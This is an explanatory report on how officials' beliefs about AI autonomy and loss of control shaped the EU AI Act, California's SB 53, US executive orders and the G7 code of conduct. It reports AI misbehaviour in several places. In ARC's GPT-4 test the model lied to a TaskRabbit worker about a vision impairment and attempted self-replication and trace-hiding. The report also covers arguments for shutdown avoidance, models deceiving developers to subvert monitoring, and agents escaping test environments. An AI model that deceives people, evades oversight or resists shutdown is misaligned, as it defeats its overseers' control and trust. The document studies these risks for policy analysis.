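# How policymakers' informal beliefs about AI agency shaped rules for general-purpose models

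## The rules, the assumption and the test of influence

Since 2023 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have produced laws, executive orders and voluntary codes for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 define the models they cover largely by measurable quantities (computation, number of customers and revenue). Both also contain control clauses, which are provisions, binding or not, that name a model's escape from human control or resistance to it as a risk.

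Under Article 51 in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, current to July 2026, a model belongs to the strictest class of general-purpose models if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that computers perform on decimal numbers. A machine doing a billion billion of them every second would need almost four months to reach that total. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model in that class by its own decision. It must then weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size of the data set, the number of registered end-users, and whether the model is available to at least 10,000 business users in the Union.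 The annex mentions autonomy only within an item about benchmarks, although Recital 110, an introductory paragraph in the Commission's edition, mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves".

California's SB 53 has the same mixture. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarizes one of these as a model using "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to subvert monitoring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, similarly referred to models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", as quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

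A count of arithmetic operations is at best a rough guide to what a model can do (its capability), and a worse guide to what it tends to do (its propensity). So someone had to bring the idea that a model might escape or deceive people into the drafting from elsewhere, and the legal texts rarely record who did.

### Models, agents and systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. British and American officials more often write about frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A model is one component of a system such as ChatGPT, which also includes an interface and other software.

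A chatbot takes a message and returns text. If someone asks it how to reach Lyon on Friday, it lists some trains, and the person then does the booking. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but can also act. It opens the railway's website, picks a train, pays, and puts the journey in the calendar, choosing its own steps. A system's degree of agency is how far it pursues goals through its own choice of steps, without instruction at each one.

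EU law has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently and broadly agree only that an agent takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it. It holds that the Act's general definitions already cover agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates models with systemic risk.

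Those general definitions leave some room for machines with goals of their own. An older American definition in the U.S. Code refers to "human-defined objectives", which implies that a person set the goal. The Act's definition of an AI system refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for a goal that nobody wrote down. Such a goal can be harmless, like the implicit objective of a spam filter that learned from examples of spam.

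Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be significant, for instance for public health, security or fundamental rights. It must be able to spread at scale through the products that firms build on the model. And it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

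The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models is hard to interpret. If it refers to whole categories of risk, it could exclude many of them, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues therefore reluctantly count a risk as specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. They object that this reading leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination, which less advanced models can cause just as easily. A model's escape from control fits the definition much better, since a weak model could hardly achieve it.

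### Autonomy, unintended goals and control-seeking

Public discussion of advanced models often conflates three claims. The first is that a model acts autonomously, carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. The second is that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The third, and most alarming, is that it seeks control, meaning it gains resources or influence, or avoids correction or shutdown, to pursue a goal.

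A robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference between working autonomously and resisting shutdown. It plans a route, steers round the chairs and finishes the flat while the owner is out, so it is autonomous in an ordinary sense. It still stops when someone presses the button, and being able to clean unsupervised does not make it resist shutdown.

Now suppose the manufacturer trained the machine by rewarding the weight of dirt it picked up, and it learned to empty its own bin and vacuum the same dirt again. It would have a goal the manufacturer did not intend, and the carpet would stay dirty, but the button would still switch it off. To seek control, the machine would also have to represent the possibility that someone could switch it off, connect that with collecting less dirt, have some way to prevent it, and rank collecting dirt above the owner's wishes.

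A serious argument connects these claims. A system will usually achieve less of its goal once someone has switched it off, so a capable enough planner with almost any fixed goal would achieve more of it by avoiding shutdown. But the argument depends on the system having a goal and foresight, not just autonomy, and how often actual models meet those conditions has to be tested.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, split agency into independent operation (carrying on without asking), goal persistence (adapting when a first attempt fails) and preference rigidity (keeping the same priorities whatever the task). They propose to measure each inside the model and adjust it separately. An agent running critical infrastructure, for example, might have high persistence and little independence. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that this works. The split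 is still useful because it isolates persistence, which helps an agent do its job when a file is missing but can also lead it to find a way round an instruction to stop.

Loss of control is a broader notion than control-seeking, covering any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In a literature review, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report a distinction between an active form, in which the system undermines human control, and a passive form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. A hospital that let software schedule its wards until no one on the staff could do it by hand would have lost control even though the software never sought it. A clause about loss of control therefore commits its drafters to a belief in control-seeking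 machines only if the rest of the wording does.

Summaries easily lose these distinctions. SB 53 describes a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the law, describes a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The guide adds the word "deliberately", though the statute's "to subvert" already hints at intent.

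### Informal beliefs and the evidence for them

An informal belief is an assumption that an official voices or acts on without setting out evidence for it in the official record. The belief may be true, and the official may have had strong grounds for it, such as a classified briefing, that never entered the record. A claim presented with its evidence is not an informal belief. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), for example, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tied their concern to incidents in which AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards".

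Speeches are the most plentiful evidence of what officials believe, but among the weakest. Narayan delivered *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) as the UK's AI minister on 12 October 2026, the same day the government announced a package of protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A minister announcing such measures has good reason to emphasise the danger they address, whatever the minister privately thinks of it. Conversely, an official who is alarmed about AI may talk only of jobs and growth, because warnings about runaway machines would sound eccentric in a budget debate.

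There is better evidence of what policymakers believe, but less of it. A statement counts for more when the speaker has something to lose by making it, as when a minister in a business-friendly government asks for a restriction that companies oppose. Private notes and emails count for more than press releases, and a view that somebody has repeated to different audiences for years counts for more than one first expressed when a bill was introduced. Spending is also evidence, because a government that pays people to test for a behaviour presumably thinks the behaviour is possible, though perhaps not likely.

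None of this applies neatly to a legislature, because its members don't share a single set of beliefs. Hundreds of them can vote for a paragraph that a handful of people drafted and most members never looked at. The relevant beliefs are those of the few people who wrote the wording or insisted on it.

### Four tests of influence

Even a sincere belief may have had no effect on the rules. Four tests help show whether a belief influenced a provision: wording, timing and access, the reasons given at the time, and whether the provision would probably have existed without the belief.

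SB 53's definition of an AI model shares wording with Article 3 of the AI Act. Both describe a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". The older definition in the U.S. Code differs on exactly these points, so the match is more than what anyone defining AI would happen to write, and it passes the test of influence. It shows that the two texts are related, but not that one was derived from the other, because both resemble a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised in November 2023.

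The phrase "systemic risk" fails the same test. It appears in EU financial law, in the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and in the AI Act, but Hacker and colleagues find that it means something different in each. In financial law it means a disruption of the whole financial system. In platform law it covers a list of social harms and applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. In the AI Act it depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The shared phrase is therefore not enough to show that the AI Act's picture of danger came from banking supervision.

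**Timing and access.** A source can influence a text only if it reaches the writers before they finish. On 23 July 2026, members of the US House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. The incident came first, and the bill's writers could easily have known about it because it was in the news. The same incident cannot explain SB 53, which California had enacted almost ten months earlier.

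The date a bill is introduced is also a poor guide to when its text was written. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and transparency reports, was introduced on the same day as the shutdown bill. But its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft was already circulating by 9 July, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned it.

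One test of influence is whether people involved in the drafting gave a written reason for a change while the text was still changing, which is better evidence than what they remember later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did so in its September 2025 analysis, attributing a long list of cuts to SB 53 to a wish "to address opposition concerns". For example, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This is good evidence that opponents influenced how far the law reached, but it is no evidence about where the clause on deceptive models came from.

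Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the House shutdown bill, also gave a reason at the time. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports his argument that the law is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm". This reason came from the right person at the right time, but it still fails the test because it could justify almost any AI bill. It does not explain why a shutdown power in particular seemed to be the remedy.

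The most important test, and the one that relies most on judgement, is whether the provision would have existed without the belief. The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to protect them against theft and misuse, a duty that The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists alongside model evaluations and incident reports. This duty fails the test as evidence of a belief that models might seek control, because ordinary worry about thieves and hackers is enough to explain it. SB 53's clause on deceptive techniques passes because it would have no point unless somebody thought a model might deceive its developer, though the test does not show who thought so.

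Earlier drafts make such judgements less speculative. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves a version of the bill that required independent audits from January 2030, a requirement missing from the final law. The draft is a reasonable guide to the law California would have had without the opposition, though the governor might have vetoed it, as he did its predecessor, SB 1047.

### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

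The dates of the federal orders come from the Congressional Research Service, the date of SB 53 comes from CalMatters, and the date of the June 2026 House draft comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| Date | Where | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | UK | White paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* |
| October 2023 | UK | Discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* |
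| 30 October 2023 | US | Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 1 November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Governor's veto of SB 1047 |
| 24 October 2024 | US | National security memorandum on AI |
| 20 January 2025 | US | Executive Order 14148, rescinding Order 14110 |
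| 10 July 2025 | EU | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models |
| 18 July 2025 | EU | Commission guidelines for general-purpose AI models |
| 29 September 2025 | California | SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| December 2025 | New York | RAISE Act signed |
| March 2026 | US | National Policy Framework for AI |
| 2 June 2026 | US | Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security |
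| 4 June 2026 | US | Bipartisan House draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte |
| 5 June 2026 | US | National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 |
| 23 July 2026 | US | House "kill switch" bill and FRONTIER Act |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | Consolidated AI Act with the Digital Omnibus amendments |
| 12 October 2026 | UK | Government measures against AI risks |
| 18 November 2026 | UK | Commons committee report, *Guardrails for growth* |

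## Where officials' ideas about AI came from

The idea of a machine that escapes or deceives its makers was already familiar to the people who drafted control clauses. Novelists and film-makers had been describing such machines for decades, and in 2023 well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies began warning governments about AI in earnest. It is fairly easy to show that officials heard these warnings, but much harder to show that the warnings changed any rule.

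### A film at Camp David

The best-known story of influence is about President Biden and a Tom Cruise film. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. The film's villain is "the Entity", a rogue sentient AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed told the reporters that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

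Reed's remark is consistent with Biden having already been worried about AI, and the rest of the article makes that very likely. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He questioned executives and campaigners at several gatherings, one of them in San Francisco in June, before the film reached American cinemas. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien report that these fakes led Biden to give priority to labelling and watermarking AI output in the order, but they don't connect the film to any part of it.

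The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that same week, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, that the film's role was "modest at best". He suspected that the fakes affected Biden more and the film affected Reed more. He also collected six headlines from outlets that had repackaged the anecdote. Entertainment Weekly wrote that Biden signed the order "after watching new Mission: Impossible movie", and The Times of London said it would explain how the film "stoked Joe Biden's AI fears". None of the six articles added anything about the order to what the Associated Press had already reported. Drezner had more reason than most to welcome the story, since he has written a book on zombies and international relations and teaches students how popular culture informs policy.

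The drafters could have written the order's reference to models that evade human control through deception even if Biden had not seen the film. The phrase resembles the film's plot, but scientists had been publicly warning of much the same thing for months.

A weaker claim, that stories get politicians to pay attention, is more plausible. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment from late 2021 in which Schiff and Schiff emailed each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group got only background on the organisation sending the email. Legislators who received a story were about 30% more likely to engage than the control group, and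 just as likely as those who received expert information. Engaging meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured interest rather than belief. The stories it describes were about policing and competition with China, and none involved a machine out of control.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both later testified to a Senate subcommittee, as Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

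No government imposed a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said at the hearing where Bengio and Russell testified, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Yet he also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach attributes this combination to a belief, common among the senators, that nobody can stop a technology once it is on its way. Blumenthal seems to have accepted much of the scientists' alarm but rejected their remedy.

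The statement that followed in May 2023 proposed no remedy for people to reject. Its single sentence called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about the risks of AI. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

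The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI was short, which probably helped it attract a wide range of signatures, but it did not say how AI might cause extinction. It could apply equally to a terrorist using a model to design a virus or a model escaping from its developer. An official could therefore repeat it without holding any view about whether machines seek control.

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted in full the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023). The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in a speech that October.

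Von der Leyen's speech shows that the statement had reached the head of the EU's executive within four months, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, but it is weak evidence that the statement affected the text. She asked for no change to the Act, which she called "already a blueprint for the whole world", and wanted the legislators to adopt it as soon as possible. She also proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, which fits poorly with a warning about extinction. None of her proposals dealt with a model escaping or resisting control. If the statement influenced the Act's wording, it did so through other people.

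A list of eminent signatories can also give officials the impression that experts agree more than they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. The report also distinguishes between the capabilities a model would need to escape control and its propensity to use them, a distinction the one-sentence statement does not make.

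### From the signatures to the briefing room

The campaign group ControlAI later used the May 2023 statement to persuade British politicians individually. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures. She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

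García Martínez found that if she asserted that AI could cause extinction, the burden of proof fell on her. So she presented the statement with its list of signatories and watched the politician read the names. A typical remark was "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." After that, she explained why an advanced system might not do what its developers want. For evidence, she recommends a December 2024 paper on scheming by frontier models and a short video about it by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. If a politician objected that company bosses were hyping their products, she pointed to Bengio and Hinton, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

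One in three of the lawmakers she met went on to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. The figure is ControlAI's own, and politicians who agree to such a meeting are probably more open to the message than their colleagues. Still, signing publicly is a bigger commitment for a politician than agreeing politely in a meeting. These lawmakers heard who was worried before they heard why. Some people she spoke to assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, which fits the Entity better than it fits the argument scientists actually make. She would answer that a system need only infer, correctly, that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own long-term goals.

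ControlAI now lists more than 100 UK lawmakers as supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. It says it also advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 11 MPs as co-sponsors, including John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, who had both signed up to the campaign. This is an unusually short and well-documented path from a briefing to the text of an amendment, although the amendment may not pass.

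### Company leaders and "already next year"

According to the text of *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen said in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its budget in advance, and she wanted more freedom to move money when circumstances changed, whether because of AI or floods.

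The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, requested documents to find out what the forecast was based on. The Commission answered about three months later, citing its departments' professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* lists them as Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The reply also contained a link associated with ChatGPT, and the Irish group complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was using AI to write public documents without disclosing it.

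On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, as MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they attribute the forecast to Amodei, Huang and Altman and dismiss their words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They leave out Bengio, which is significant because he is a university professor who had signed both of the 2023 letters, and a charge of marketing hardly fits him. The signers also asked for rigorous assessment of future claims about AI and access to independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures.

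According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This is hard to reconcile with a speech in which von der Leyen gave a date.

"Around 2050" was a fair summary of what researchers used to think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median estimate for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. A 13-year shift between two surveys suggests that the median is not a very reliable benchmark, but the forecast of "next year" was much earlier than either estimate. The forecast was also a looser claim,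 since a machine could approach human reasoning well before it outperformed people at everything.

Von der Leyen's informal belief that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 turned out to be largely correct. In a 2025 survey cited in the same review, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but in that field AI did more than approach the human level. The scientists who criticized von der Leyen were right that she had offered no evidence and that three of her four sources had money at stake, but they were wrong to treat the forecast itself as absurd.

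Von der Leyen was forecasting what AI would be able to do, and she said nothing about models resisting control by the people in charge of them. The speech also cannot explain anything in the AI Act's original text, because the Act had been in force for more than nine months when she gave it.

The documented effects of such optimism are mostly on promotion and spending. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which anticipates "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to its "AI first" policy of considering AI as a possible solution whenever organisations make strategic decisions. Both had publicly sided with the November letter, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the plan's wording. Company leaders have also kept their access. In June 2026 von der Leyen spoke about AI at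 Evian to G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei (The Sun Daily, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*, 2026).

### What surveys and hearings reveal about officials' beliefs

One president's weekend and another's speeches are too little evidence to generalise about policymakers. Surveys would be better, but researchers surveying politicians about AI have mostly asked about other topics.

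Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, have the largest sample. They surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, with the release of ChatGPT in between. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Officials also became gloomier about AI's overall effect by 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative, but in 2023 the figures were 22% and 55%. (The authors also used this question in an experiment on the respondents, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

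Of the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected it to increase misinformation. None of the reported results concern autonomous systems or loss of control. The closest is a general question about regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% favoured. The survey's second wave came after the March 2023 letter and overlapped with the May statement, so these may have contributed to the change in mood. ChatGPT may have contributed too, and the survey can't separate their effects.

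YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The questions covered jobs, fairness, the speed of development and uses such as disinformation and financial scoring, and Appraise reports none on loss of control. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, a day before the survey closed, so the survey could capture little of any effect it had on MPs' views.

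State legislators matter more for laws like SB 53, but the evidence about them is weaker. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. The questions covered whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, how to weigh ethics against innovation, and which uses and policy tools legislators favoured. With so few replies, the sample may overrepresent people already interested in AI, and the survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

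No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress, members of the European Parliament or Commission officials whether they expect AI models to resist human control, so it is unknown how common that belief is among the people who write the rules. The nearest thing to a measurement is ControlAI's one-in-three figure, which is based on people who had just attended a briefing designed to convince them.

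Hearings are another source of evidence, because politicians speak there at length and on the record. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept putting forward and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies' AI serves American values. Fear of losing control of AI is not among them. But Leach was looking for signs of industry influence, and she gives representative quotations without counting how often each theme came up, so senators may have voiced that fear quite often without it becoming one of her themes.

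Leach's most useful observation for tracing beliefs is that caveats tend to disappear. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Warnings about AI might lose their caveats in the same way, though Leach did not test that.

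### Competing stories about AI risk

Other researchers start from stories about AI and look for traces of them in policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare how three camps describe the future, the social order, the role of technology, and how much power people have to change course. They use one text from each camp. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that warns about superintelligent AI, represents people who fear human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents those who want to speed AI up, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms.

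According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all believe that the future is more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy they propose. They disagree about most other things. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to pursue its own goals, gather resources and disempower humanity, and it wants an international "off switch". Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulators as an obstacle. DAIR thinks AI will deepen existing inequalities unless communities can refuse harmful systems.

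Of the three stories, only MIRI's is about machines that seek control, so if any of them influenced the control clauses, it was presumably MIRI's. Oldenburg and Papyshev do see an affinity between fears of extinction and the British AI Security Institute's interest in deception and loss of control. They also read the computing threshold in Biden's order as a sign of deterministic thinking, since it is based on the assumption that more computation means more danger.

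But an affinity is much weaker than evidence of influence. MIRI published its text in 2025, after both Biden's order and the AI Act, so it cannot have shaped either of them, even if its ideas are older. A single text also represents a whole camp poorly, and many signatories of the 2023 letters would reject MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the biggest gap in the evidence, writing that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", whether through lobbying, the media or some other route. They suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

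They also describe the AI Act as a law informed by critical scholarship and concerned with present harms rather than speculative future risks. That description fits much of the Act, but not Recital 110, which mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves". Comparing manifestos cannot show who added that wording.

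## How wording on control and self-replication reached the AI Act

Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions the risks of models copying themselves and of "unintended issues of control". The wording on copying comes almost unchanged from a code of conduct that the G7 published on 30 October 2023. The G7 had adapted a list of promises that AI companies made to the White House, and a laboratory test of GPT-4 probably influenced that list. The wording on control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed on 1 November 2023.

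### The replication test of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long description of its risks, the *GPT-4 System Card*. According to the card, OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current one, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one case the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep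 out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so on its own, and described the risk as "speculative". OpenAI also acknowledged that ARC had not trained GPT-4 for these tasks and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

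OpenAI wanted the test because of the argument that seeking control helps a system achieve almost any goal. But ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate when given the task, so the result is evidence about its capability, not its propensity to try unprompted. Later models have done better. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 AI systems tested could copy themselves.

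### From the companies' commitments to the G7

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team new models, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of the commitments, lists five kinds of risk that the companies agreed to give "significant attention". Four concern weapons, hacking, physical systems and social harms such as bias. The other, fourth on the list, is "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".

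ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources, avoid shutdown and copy itself. Of these, the White House list includes only copying, and it omits ARC's finding that GPT-4 had failed to copy itself. A list of things to test may not be the place to report earlier findings, but anyone who first read about the idea there would not have learned of the failure. Leach noticed caveats disappearing in a similar way from senators' remarks about AI, though those remarks were optimistic and this was a warning.

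No published document shows that the item came from the GPT-4 test, but the inference is reasonable. OpenAI took part in both, only four months separate them, and the commitments name GPT-4 as one of the models that a new model would have to surpass before the commitments applied. However, the idea was already in circulation. OpenAI traces the term "self-replication" back at least to the Morris worm, a program that spread from computer to computer in 1988. Someone at another company or in the White House could have suggested the item without thinking of ARC.

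Another group of companies signed a second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in September 2023. The item on copying is the same, but these companies had to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company whose model could do little more than generate images could presumably skip the item on copying.

The link from the White House to the G7 is better documented. The July text includes a promise to work with "allies and partners" on an international code of conduct, and the United States belongs to the G7. The G7's later *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is also voluntary and lists much the same risks in much the same order. On hacking, for example, both texts refer to "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" and add that such capabilities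 can be useful for defence.

The G7's officials changed the item on self-replication from a "capacity" that developers should test for to one of several "risks", and added the words "or training other models". They published no explanation of the addition. The phrase might refer to a model that builds its own successor, which would be alarming if nobody had asked it to. It could equally cover the routine practice of using a large model's output to train a smaller one.

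At least one journalist connected the code with ARC's work at the time. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported the G7's warning about self-replication and then described the GPT-4 test. The article called the code "a tacit endorsement" of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. The code gives little support to that reading, because it asks organisations to consider self-replication "as appropriate" and does not explain what would happen if a model replicated itself.

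### The G7's list in Recital 110

In the European Commission's edition of the official text, one very long sentence in Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified". After the phrase about control, it lists the seven items on the G7's list in the same order, starting with weapons and hacking and ending with a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or "an entire domain activity", an odd expression that also appears in the G7's code.

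Recital 110 also repeats a punctuation mistake from the G7 code. The White House text refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the G7 code and the recital both omit the comma after "design", leaving "design acquisition". The shared mistake is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it shows that the recital's drafters worked from the G7's version of the list and not directly from the companies' commitments.

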